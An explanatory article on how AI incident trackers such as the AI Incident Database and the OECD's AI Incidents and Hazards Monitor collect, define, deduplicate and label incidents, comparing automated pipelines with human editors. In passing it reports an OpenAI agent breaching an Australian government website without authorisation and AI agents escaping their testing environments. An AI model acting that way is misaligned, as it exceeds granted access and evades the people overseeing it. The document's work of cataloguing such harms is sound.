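# Automated Collection and Human Curation in AI Incident Trackers

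## What AI incident trackers record and how an entry gets in

An AI incident tracker is a public database or feed that records events in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian or a scam that uses a cloned voice. Human editors add the entries to some trackers, software that scans the news adds them to others, and a few trackers combine the two methods.

The idea of an AI incident tracker comes from aviation. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that mature industries record their failures in databases and learn from them, while AI companies had no such databases and kept repeating their mistakes. American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to a regulator, but nobody had to report AI failures, so the founders of the AI Incident Database relied on what the popular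 or research press had covered. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took search terms from two existing lists of links, ran them through Google and opened the promising results on the first three pages. Trackers still rely mostly on news, although laws in the European Union and California now require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these laws don't require anyone to publish the reports.

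People use AI incident trackers in two ways. An engineer who wants to know how delivery robots fail can look up the two that crashed into Chicago bus shelters within days of each other in March 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). An analyst counts entries to see which harms are growing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), for example, sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts between them. A wrong entry wastes a minute of the engineer's time, but it makes the analyst's count inaccurate.

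### The main trackers and their sizes

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public, and human editors decide which become entries. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also reviews submissions, but its scope is wider because it includes controversies as well as incidents.

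The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software automatically collects clusters of news articles, and language models sort, group and label them.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker does not gather its own reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model reads incidents from AIID (1,600 by November 2026) and classifies each by risk, cause and severity. Unlike the other trackers, the AI Vulnerability Database is closer to a list of known defects than to a log of accidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, describe it as a catalogue of the ways models, datasets and systems can fail.

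Agarwal and Nene also counted the entries in AIID and AIAAIC in May 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues counted those in AIID and AIM two years later. The newest figures come from the trackers' own pages.

| Date | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2024 | 657 incidents | 905 incidents | – |
| Spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | – | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Late November to early December 2026 | incident numbers up to at least 1817 | – | about 19,533 incidents and hazards |

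The last AIID figure is the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page. It is not an exact count because editors sometimes merge two entries and retire a number.

AIM grows much faster than AIID. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 records in mid-September 2026, some 1,900 more than eleven weeks earlier, or about 24 a day. AIID added 148 incident numbers from May through July, fewer than two a day. Part of the difference comes from what each tracker counts, since more than a third of AIM's records in the spring were hazards, events that have not yet harmed anyone. With hazards excluded, AIM was still about six times the size of AIID. Software may find harms that people miss. It may also let in more records that don't belong or split one event into several, and Mengesha and colleagues see signs of both problems in AIM.

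### Two definitions of an incident

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The definition in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is longer. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must "directly or indirectly" lead to harm, and the harm must be of a listed kind:

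- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms but has not done so. AIID has a roughly equivalent category, the AI issue, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or has yet to be detected. AIID's editors keep issues separate from incidents.

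The words "alleged" and "near" largely determine what the AIID definition covers. "Alleged" means that editors record a claim of harm without deciding whether it is true. The OECD's definition requires harm that happened, though the difference is smaller in practice. When parents in eight American states sued Google over its Gemini tools in schools, AIM listed the suit as an incident, and the machine-written explanation on the OECD's page refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)".

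The word "near" makes a bigger difference. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped close to oncoming traffic. AIID lists this as Incident 1539, under a title that mentions no collision or injury. AIID defines a near harm as a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Under the OECD's wording, the Zoox case is a hazard at most, because the car led to no harm. The two trackers' counts of robotaxi incidents would therefore differ even if both had found every event and applied their own rules perfectly.

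AIM also records items that AIID's guide presumptively excludes, such as forecasts and speculative scenarios that come without an event. On 1 December 2026, AIM recorded a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as a hazard. He had warned that advanced AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets, but nothing else had happened. The OECD's own definition may not cover this entry either, since it describes a hazard as an event or circumstance that could lead to harm, and a prediction about AI is not a dangerous use of it.

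AIAAIC's definition is looser than both. It covers a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". One of its entries concerns scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene reasonably judged that this did not meet the OECD definition of the time, since the episode was embarrassing but it is hard to identify anyone it injured.

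### Four decisions and one court filing

In every tracker, people or software must find reports, decide which ones qualify, group those about the same event, and label the resulting record. A report here is a single source document, such as a news article or court filing. A record is the tracker's own entry for the event, with one or more reports attached.

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. The motion contained legal errors generated by an AI tool and is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

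AIID depends on people noticing incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read that describe an incident, though some use keyword alerts and searches. Editors also search for incidents themselves. After AI-made election videos in Kosovo caught his attention, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage, which led to a cluster of Kosovo entries. Incident 1558 entered the database between the start of May and the end of July, at least three weeks after the motion reached the court. AIM's software runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier.

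**Qualifying.** AIID's editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between that system and the harm, actual harm or a credible near miss, and good enough evidence. The motion easily meets most of these criteria, since it is a dated document that probably would not have contained these errors without the AI output. Harm is harder to establish. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, the guide would treat them as a product error or an issue. Once the firm filed the motion, the errors burdened a court and the other parties, which is enough for AIID even if the firm later corrects them. Meeting the OECD's list would take more argument, because a judge who spends an afternoon on bad citations has suffered no injury. The damage would have to count as harm to a community or a breach of a legal obligation.

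**Grouping.** A second newspaper story about the motion, or a later sanction or apology, goes under Incident 1558 as a further report or a response. A similarly flawed brief from another firm is a separate incident. For example, the same batch of entries includes a brief by the firm Boies Schiller that cites a nonexistent case, which is listed as Incident 1555.

The rule of one entry per event is simple, but harder to automate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website without authorisation. AIID's Incident 1707 apparently covers this breach and groups six reports. On 10 November AIM published a record titled "Australia Establishes AI Regulator After OpenAI Agent Breaches Government Website", which the OECD's page classes as an incident because of the June breach. AIID's editors would treat the new regulator as a response to an event they had already recorded.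 If AIM already held a record from when the breach first made the news, it now has two records of the same breach, and the later one is dated November.

The incident date for Sullivan & Cromwell's motion is the day it was filed, not the day a newspaper reported it. Editors list the firm as the deployer, the party that used the system, and add the broader tag "law firms" so that a search for similar cases will find it. They can list the court and the parties to the case as harmed. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess the developer, the company that built the tool, from something like a law firm's list of clients, and to name one only if a source does.

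An entry's title can change too. In August 2026 the title used the words "Reportedly Filed" for the firm's motion, but the version that the guide offers as a model in October presents the errors as fact. The MIT tracker then adds further labels to AIID's records, using its own categories of risk and severity. AIM's models attach labels when a record first appears. For the Australian case, these include the harm types "public interest" and "reputational" and a rating for how autonomously the agent acted.

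### Precision, recall, base rate and kappa

Claims about which arrangement works better depend on a few measures that are easy to misread. Suppose software sifts 1,000 news events about AI in a day, and a careful editor separately judges the same 1,000. The numbers below are invented, but the scale is roughly AIM's. The OECD says its system analyses about 1,000 AI events a day. It gives the daily yield as around 10 records in one place and 30 in another.

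| | Editor: qualifies | Editor: does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepts | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Software rejects | 2 | 970 | 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

We assume for now that the editor is always right. The base rate is the share of all items that qualify, before any filtering, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of accepted items that qualify, here 8 of 28, or 29%. The other 20 accepted items are false positives, which do not meet the tracker's definition. Recall is the share of qualifying items that the software accepted, here 8 of 10, or 80%.

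Software that wrongly accepts only 2% of irrelevant events still produces a feed that is mostly wrong, because there are 99 irrelevant events for every relevant one. Out of 10,000 events, it would accept 80 of the 100 relevant ones and 198 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. If it were instead given 1,000 items of which half were relevant, the same software would accept 400 relevant items and about 10 irrelevant ones, and its precision would rise to 98%. AIM starts from all news that mentions AI, while AIID starts from documents that a person already thought worth sending, so a method's precision on one is a poor guide to its precision on the other.

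Raw agreement is even more flattering. The software and the editor agree on 978 of the 1,000 events, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program that rejected everything would agree with the editor on 990. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

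kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the software accepts 2.8% of events and the editor accepts 1%. If each picked at random at those rates, they would agree on (0.028 × 0.01) + (0.972 × 0.99), or 96.26% of events. Kappa is therefore (0.978 − 0.9626) / (1 − 0.9626), or about 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is also the score of the program that rejects everything.

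Kappa does not assume that either party is right, so it can also compare two people. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten AIID incidents from the same instructions. The study used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and changing a single answer could shift the 0.56 considerably. The severity figure rests on more data, with 100 ratings, ten for each incident. If trained people agree this weakly about severity, the assumption that the editor is always right does not hold for that label, and a precision score for software that assigns it depends heavily on whose answers are treated as correct.

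## The case for automated collection from news

The simplest argument for automated collection is that people cannot read enough news. The OECD's software examines about 1,000 AI-related news events a day for AIM. If an editor needed two minutes for each, one day's events would take 33 hours, so more than four people would have to work full days, including weekends. To build *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI incidents drawn mainly from English and Chinese news, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran 5.35 million AI-related articles through a language model. One person reading an article a minute would need about 50 years of full-time work to read them all.

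Neither team says what its software costs to run, so outsiders can't work out a cost per record. But the software would have to be very expensive to cost more than the human readers it replaces.

### Speed, volume and a single rule

When the OECD launched AIM, the first need it listed was "real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions about AI". AIM can list an event within days of the first coverage, while the Sullivan & Cromwell motion took at least three weeks to reach AIID. How much this difference matters depends on the user. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December 2026, opens with a link to an AIM record dated 8 October about AI agents that escaped their testing environments. A database that took a month to list the event would have been fast enough for this post. A month would be too slow for a regulator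 who wants to warn banks about a voice-cloning scam while the calls are still going out.

The number of records matters most for tracking trends. In its paper on media trends, the OECD separated themes whose share of coverage was rising from those that were declining or came and went. AIM held 14,530 records in spring 2026, which would average about 1,040 for each of the paper's 14 themes. AIID's 1,460 incidents would average about 104 per theme, or fewer than two a month over five years. At that level, a rise from one incident to three the next month could easily be chance.

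The OECD can also use AIM to calculate what share of AI news concerns incidents, because the software looks at all AI-related events and not only the harmful ones. In September 2026 the OECD told visitors to AIM that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "gone down as a share of all AI news". AIID can't produce such a figure, since nobody records the articles that its contributors read and did not submit. The share can be misleading, however, because it falls when AI companies announce more products, even if just as many people get hurt.

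Automated collection is also more consistent. AIID's contents depend partly on what contributors happen to read and what interests its editors, as with the cluster of Kosovo entries. AIM applies the same method to every event, wherever it happened. Even a poor method can show useful trends if its error rate stays constant. Suppose the software wrongly admits one irrelevant event for every two real ones, this year and next. If real incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,200, the tracker's count rises from 1,500 to 1,800. Both counts are 50% too high, but the growth rate of 20% is correct. The argument fails if the error rate changes, for instance because journalists write more speculative stories about AI or because the OECD switches to a different model.

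Software can also apply a new rule to old records. The OECD says it is relabelling everything AIM collected before November 2024, when language models replaced an older classifier.

Language coverage is the weakest part of the case so far. In September 2026, AIM's language filter offered Arabic, English, French and German, but not Chinese, Spanish or Hindi. Zhang and colleagues call their sources multilingual, but all of their news is in English or Chinese, apart from the reports they took from AIID and AIAAIC. Including Chinese news does at least address a large gap in coverage.

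### How AIM turns news into records

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that monitors news worldwide and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". When AIM launched, the OECD cited 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, but its current methodology gives a figure of 150,000 articles a day. The smaller figure may cover only English, since an older OECD methodological note, *Event Registry data*, gives the same number for English articles.

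Event Registry also tags each event with the concepts it involves, and AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". The tags identify a story's subject but not whether anyone was harmed, so AIM retrieves product launches as well as fatal crashes. It would miss a story about a benefits office whose "computer system" rejected valid claims if the story had no AI-related tag.

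Language models then use Event Registry's summary of each event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, first removes events that seem unrelated, and GPT-4o, a larger model, classifies the rest. This saves money because the larger model processes fewer events, but GPT-4o cannot recover an incident that GPT-4o mini has removed. If each model kept 95% of the real incidents it received (an invented figure), the two in sequence would keep about 90% (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025).

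A summary can be wrong, so the models next classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident, then change the label to hazard because two of its three articles are classified as hazards. For instance, the summary might say that a hospital chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to a patient, while two of the three articles explain that a nurse caught the error before the patient took anything. The event would then be labeled a hazard, and AIM would avoid recording an injury that never happened.

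The vote can also introduce an error, because every article counts equally, however good its reporting. If two outlets reprint an early wire story about the nurse, and the third learns from the family that the patient did take the dose, the vote still labels the event a hazard by two to one.

The OECD's description also leaves unclear how AIM treats an event when one article is classified as an incident and two as unrelated. The description says an event becomes "unrelated" if none of its articles qualifies as an incident or hazard, which would keep this event, but a simple majority would remove it. If AIM follows the "none" rule, a misread summary and a single misread article are enough to let in an irrelevant event.

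For each remaining event, o3-mini, another OpenAI model, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the severity, country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets. AIM chooses the articles by each outlet's ranking in its own country, so that large American outlets don't displace a leading Kenyan newspaper. Visitors can search by these details to find, for example, deaths in one country that involved AI systems acting without a human in the loop.

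Finally, AIM checks whether it already has the event. It converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0.

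AIM finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with it. Processing ten summaries instead of more than 19,000 keeps computing costs low. If nothing matches, AIM creates a new record. The OECD itself warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

### Outdated models, two daily yields and a disclaimer

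The OECD's list of models is probably out of date. OpenAI scheduled o3-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026 in a *Deprecation notice*, and the model is no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. AIM kept adding records in November and December, so another model probably now handles the summaries and matching. The OECD could still have access to o3-mini, because OpenAI sells some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown and Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own retirement schedule. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still work, but OpenAI will shut down both on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement.

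AIM's three listed models all date from 2024 or January 2025, so a newer model would probably classify better. But changing the model weakens the argument that automated collection is consistent, because two models can follow the same instructions and reach different decisions on borderline events. The OECD has not changed its description of AIM since at least September 2025, so a researcher who compares AIM's counts for October and December can't tell from the description whether the model changed in between.

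The same description gives both of the conflicting daily yields, around 10 records and 30. Both figures were already there in September 2025, so the 30 is not a later update. The higher figure may count events before AIM groups them, but the OECD doesn't explain the difference.

Outside evidence is also inconclusive. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put AIM's average for 2025 at about 330 incident reports a month, or 11 a day, but AIM's total grew by about 24 a day in the summer of 2026 and at much the same pace in the autumn. The difference is large enough to affect any estimate of false positives, because a filter that accepts 10 events in 1,000 is much stricter than one that accepts 30.

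The OECD "cannot guarantee and does not independently verify" the third-party information in AIM, and it warns of errors and omissions. It does not endorse the listed articles or incidents, and it asks people not to report AIM's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. Such disclaimers are normal for a site that collects other people's news, and this one is mostly about mistakes in the articles.

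The methodology includes no error rate for AIM's own models. The OECD did report 89% precision and 90% recall for the classifier it used before November 2024, but almost three quarters of the test examples were real incidents, a far higher share than in a normal day's AI news.

### RiskNet: 683 million items, 54,386 incidents

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications published RiskNet, a much larger attempt at automated collection. It contains 54,386 incident clusters, about 37 times the number of incidents in AIID that spring. The team plans to keep updating it, but it is a research dataset of news up to the end of 2025 rather than a daily feed, so only AIM supports the argument that automated collection is faster.

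The team took most of its raw material, 674 million English articles, from the Common Crawl News archive. They added 8.8 million Chinese articles from OpenNewsArchive and 340,000 trending topics from Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Douyin. They also searched Chinese news websites, licensed 2.98 million articles from China News, a commercial collection of negative news about AI, and included reports from AIID and AIAAIC.

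The first step was a keyword filter. For each article in the two open archives, a program extracted the main keywords and compared them with a list of more than 100 terms for AI technologies, systems and products. It kept any article with at least one match. The team made this filter lenient on purpose, since it only had to reduce the number of articles for the language model to process. It cut Common Crawl's 674 million articles to 2.3 million, or about one in 300, which avoided the expense of running a language model on all of them. Trending topics have only titles, so the program compared those with the list and then used a search engine to find related news reports.

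A language model then read each remaining article and decided whether it explicitly described an AI risk. In the team's own check of 2,000 articles, precision and recall for this decision were both above 95%. In the same pass, the model extracted details such as the AI system, the people involved, the cause and the outcome. An article counted as an event-level report only if it had all of the following:

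- a specific main actor
- an identifiable type of incident
- a related AI system
- a time or a place

The team classified all other reports about AI risk, such as expert commentary and policy debate, as discussion-level. It kept these, about two thirds of the risk reports, but did not use them to build incidents. AIM has no such category, though one would be useful for entries like its record of Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about asset prices. An article about that warning has a named person and a date, but no particular AI system that did anything, so RiskNet would probably treat it as discussion.

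| Collection | Language | Starting items | AI-related | Risk reports | Event-level reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl News | English | 674 million | 2.30 million | 390,000 | 80,200 |
| China News | Chinese | – | 2.98 million | 369,000 | 177,000 |
| OpenNewsArchive | Chinese | 8.8 million | 65,600 | 7,900 | 1,400 |
| Trending topics | Chinese | 340,000 | 4,480 | 790 | – |
| News websites | Chinese | – | – | 800 | – |
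| AIID | Mixed | 5,000 | – | 4,500 | 3,400 |
| AIAAIC | Mixed | 4,500 | – | 4,100 | 2,700 |
| **Total** | | **683 million** | **5.35 million** | **777,100** | **264,700** |

About two thirds of RiskNet's event-level reports (177,000 of 264,700) and half of its risk reports come from China News, a collection of about 3 million articles that a commercial supplier had already selected as negative news about AI. The starting total of 683 million articles excludes this collection, so it exaggerates how much of RiskNet's evidence came from large-scale filtering.

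RiskNet is valuable to anyone who studies AI harms in China, which English-language databases are likely to miss. Using it to compare countries is risky, however, because the English articles went through a keyword filter, while the supplier chose which China News articles to sell. A higher count for China could therefore result from how the articles were selected rather than from a higher rate of harm. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who compares countries or languages also report which sources the incidents came from.

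RiskNet's software rejected many reports that human editors had accepted. Of about 5,000 reports from AIID, it classified 4,500 as describing an AI risk and only 3,400 as describing a concrete event. The disagreement over the other 1,600 does not necessarily mean that either side made a mistake, because AIID's editors attach follow-up articles to an incident, and a follow-up may leave out the date or place that RiskNet requires. But the result suggests that RiskNet's test for a concrete event is strict and will tend to exclude harms that journalists describe vaguely.

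Software then used a cautious matching rule to group the event-level reports into the 54,386 clusters, averaging about five reports each. The team labelled the clusters by risk level, cause and subject with a version of Qwen3-14B that they had trained further. Because anyone can download the original model and keep running it, the team can label next year's incidents with the same model. The OECD can't count on this because it uses models that OpenAI retires.

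### What the builders concede

Both systems' builders acknowledge the limits of news. When the OECD launched AIM, it described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg". Its overview page, *AI Incidents*, says AIM is "not the final product" and calls it a "reality check" on whether the OECD's reporting framework and definitions work in practice.

AIM still carries a beta label, and its subtitle in September 2026 was "Automated media discourse monitor of AI incidents and hazards". This description is more modest and more accurate than the methodology's goal of tracking *actual* incidents and hazards in real time. AIM can measure what journalists write about AI harm, but a rise in its count could mean more harm, more coverage of the same amount of harm, or both.

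Zhang and colleagues similarly concede that RiskNet's counts are observations from the available media, not an exhaustive measure of real-world harm. They consider the labels best suited to studying many incidents at once, and they caution against using RiskNet for automated high-stakes decisions or to make unsupported claims about particular people or companies. They also warn that a publication date may reflect follow-up coverage rather than the event, which can distort trends over time.

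Checking RiskNet is difficult as well. Its code, test data and a sample of incidents are public, but researchers have to apply for the full dataset. For restricted sources, they receive only metadata and the details the software extracted. To check the details extracted from a China News article, they would have to get the article from the supplier.

The OECD plans to make AIM less dependent on newspapers, partly through an open submission process for what it calls "stakeholders from diverse backgrounds". Submissions would follow the OECD's common reporting framework, a set of 29 criteria for describing an incident. They could include events that no journalist covered, but someone would have to check them because no newspaper editor would have done so.

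The other plan is to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These would help separate alleged from proven harm, since a court has usually tested claims that a newspaper only repeated. But they would arrive months or years after the event, outside AIM's four-day window, so the current software would probably treat many as new incidents.

Neither plan appears to have begun. In December 2026 the OECD still described the submission process as "currently being developed", as it had in September 2025, and still listed court rulings among its "next steps".

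## The case for human editors

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) that high-level definitions of an AI incident leave many details to the people who apply them. An editor reading a news story still has to decide whether the AI system caused the harm, how much of the story the source supports, and where the event begins and ends. AIID's editors believe that these decisions need human judgement, and that other people should be able to check it.

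The editors work from a public guide by Atherton and McGregor. Version 2, released on 1 October 2026, is much longer than the original and covers many borderline cases. Its rules are defaults, so an editor may depart from one if following it would make an entry less accurate or less fair to the evidence. The editor should leave a note if the departure affects, for example, the entry's date or the decision to name a victim.

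### From a submission to an entry

On AIID's submission form, the contributor enters the article's web address, title, author, dates and full text, and marks it as an incident or an issue. If AIID already has an entry for the event, the contributor gives its number. A contributor who can't tell should leave the question to an editor.

AIID keeps the full text of each article. Editors may remove advertisements, menus and similar clutter, but they may not paraphrase or improve the story. Anyone who doubts an entry can therefore compare it with what the journalist wrote.

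Before creating an entry, the editor searches the database for the people, places, systems and court cases in the report. The event then has to meet the same five criteria as Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. A traceable series of events can qualify as a specific event, but a trend or a general criticism can't. The exact AI model can be unknown, as long as the source establishes that AI played a part. An unjustified account suspension can count as sufficient harm, but ordinary inconvenience doesn't. At least one source has to support the essential facts.

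Editors judge causation with a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the system counts as implicated, even if people share the blame. Suppose a driver reads messages while a driver-assistance system steers into a parked lorry. The driver should have been watching the road, but would have been steering without the system, so the system counts as implicated in the crash.

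The test is hard to apply because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues concede that the answer may be impossible to obtain. For example, Incident 1783 in the AI Incident Database concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died by suicide. In a California lawsuit, his parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he said he intended to die. Nobody can find out what he would have done without the chatbot. The database's editors attribute the claim to the parents and leave the question of cause to the court.

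### Incidents, issues and variants

When AIID opened to the public in November 2020, it accepted only incidents. Two years later, its review queue contained a backlog of reports that failed the test but still seemed useful. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second, looser category for them, the AI issue. In a blog post about the paper, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of reports that did not describe incidents:

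- a story about an AI "prosecutor" developed in China, which had not yet harmed anyone
- an article on the risks of deepfakes in online relationships, which lacked a specific case
- research showing that small changes to street signs can fool machine learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited

The idea came partly from computer security, where experts list software weaknesses separately from events in which those weaknesses expose someone's data. Companies can then fix a weakness before anyone is harmed. Aviation also has two tiers, with accidents ranked above incidents. McGregor and colleagues also thought a lower tier could encourage disclosure if governments began to penalise companies for hiding incidents. A company could report a problem promptly, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave the classification for later.

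The paper's main example shows why the boundary is controversial. AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had not accepted them as incidents because they were waiting for a known case of a system misidentifying a Palestinian. They could instead have treated the surveillance itself as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. However, those harms might not pass the but-for test, because the people who operate the checkpoints might impose the same harms without facial recognition.

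Listing the reports as issues keeps them in the database while the editors wait. This isn't neutral, though, because someone who considers the surveillance a harm in itself would say the harm began on the first day.

According to the blog post, the decision usually depends on whether somebody alleges that the event meets the stricter definition. Editors therefore don't have to decide what counts as a violation of rights. This approach also gives an advantage to people who can get their allegations into a newspaper or a court filing.

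The paper introduced a third term, the variant, to save editors' time. A variant is a new event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms. If a checkpoint system misidentified hundreds of people, investigating each case fully would overwhelm the editors. They could instead attach the later cases to the first as variants, each with its own number after the incident's number.

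Version 2 of the guide keeps this definition but applies it narrowly. If nobody knows which system was behind one of the events, editors usually link the two as related incidents rather than as variants. They can also create a separate incident when listing an event as a variant would hide differences in who was responsible or where it happened.

McGregor and colleagues expected AIID's growth curve "to soon become vertical" as companies released generative AI. AIID grew from slightly more than 400 incidents in December 2022 to 1,460 in spring 2026, or by about 300 a year. The total had more than doubled during 2022, so editors were already adding over 200 a year. Because many more people now use AI, this modest acceleration probably reflects how many incidents editors can process more than how often AI causes harm.

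### Four hard cases

If a company's AI programme exposes employees' personal data because someone set up the access controls badly, the harm is real, but the AI did not cause it. A payroll system with the same access controls would have leaked the same data, so the case falls outside AIID's scope. If a chatbot with access to personnel files had revealed them to anyone who asked, the AI would have been part of the cause.

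Some entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are less clear. Incident 1356, listed on its page about chatbot developers, concerns a browser extension called Urban VPN Proxy. Security researchers reported that the extension intercepted people's private conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and it allegedly shared them with data brokers. Another careful editor might well have rejected this entry, because the chatbots themselves seem to have worked normally. If the entry qualifies because the conversations would not have existed without AI, then so would a leak of any data that a company had collected for an AI programme.

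Thousands of people may report a chatbot outage. The event has a date and the AI system is obvious, but the users have suffered only inconvenience. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to use the scale of an outage as a substitute for harm. If the outage prevented even one hospital from providing emergency care, it would count as an incident.

If an AI tool invents a court case and a colleague notices before the lawyer files the document, AIID does not count this as an incident, because nobody used the draft for anything consequential. But the case of the robot and the worker who cuts the power does count as near harm, even though in both cases a person stops an error before it hurts anyone.

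The guide's definitions suggest one way to tell them apart. Near harm requires an intervention from outside the AI system, and the "system" can include the people and workflows around the software. On this reading, a law firm's usual citation check is a safeguard that worked, while the worker who happened to be standing near the robot was lucky. But a safety driver would then be part of the robotaxi system, and a last-second grab of the wheel on a public road surely belongs in the database. A better test may be how close the error came to someone outside the organisation, which would still exclude the false citation because it never left the firm.

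If scammers use a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money and a bank employee stops the payment, AIID counts the case as a near-harm incident, provided the source documents both the scam and the intervention. The employee is clearly independent of the scammers' software, and the fake voice had already reached its target. Like the Zoox near miss, the case would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definition.

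It is often harder to tell whether the scammers used AI at all. Phone scams are much older than voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may mistake an ordinary impostor for a grandchild. Editors may apply the label "voice cloning technology" only if the source explicitly establishes that someone cloned or imitated a particular voice.

### Sources, titles and dates

Each new incident starts with a baseline report, which the editor uses to establish the basic facts. It doesn't have to be the earliest report. Atherton and McGregor prefer a public primary document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by independent journalism with clear sources. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it. Among reports of similar quality, editors choose the earliest one that readers can open without a subscription.

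The ranking does not order sources by trustworthiness. A company's statement is authoritative about what the company admits, but the company has reasons to play down its responsibility. A journalist is more independent but may depend on anonymous sources, so Atherton and McGregor think the strongest entries combine both kinds of source. AIM's majority vote has no equivalent step.

An incident's title has to match the strength of the evidence. If the only source for a claim is a pending lawsuit, editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly", as in the title of Incident 1783, "ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Suicidal Thinking Before a 15-Year-Old Boy's Death in Lebanon". Once a regulator or court formally finds a violation, the title can state the finding. A settlement doesn't change the wording if the company admits nothing. If a company admits that an event happened but disputes that it caused any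 harm, editors state the event as fact and hedge the claim of harm.

Editors date an incident by the harmful event, as they did with Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, or by the first day of harm if it continued over time. If they can't establish that date, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and failing that, the publication date of an article. For example, if job applicants sue in 2026 over software that first rejected one of them in 2023, and the source documents that rejection, editors date the incident to 2023.

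This rule makes AIID better than a list of publication dates for studying when harm happened. It also leaves counts for recent years incomplete, because editors will keep adding incidents to 2026 as lawsuits and investigations reveal them. An analyst who sees fewer incidents in the latest year should wait before concluding that AI has become safer.

Editors can attach a note to an incident to explain an unusual decision, such as why they chose a date or created a new incident instead of a variant. These notes make some of the reasoning visible, but they are optional, and under the guide, editors should use them sparingly. A rejected submission has no incident entry to hold a note, so outsiders can check what AIID accepted more easily than what it rejected.

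### Facts that editors can't find out

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and two sets of labels that researchers had added to some of them. They concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, however good the editor.

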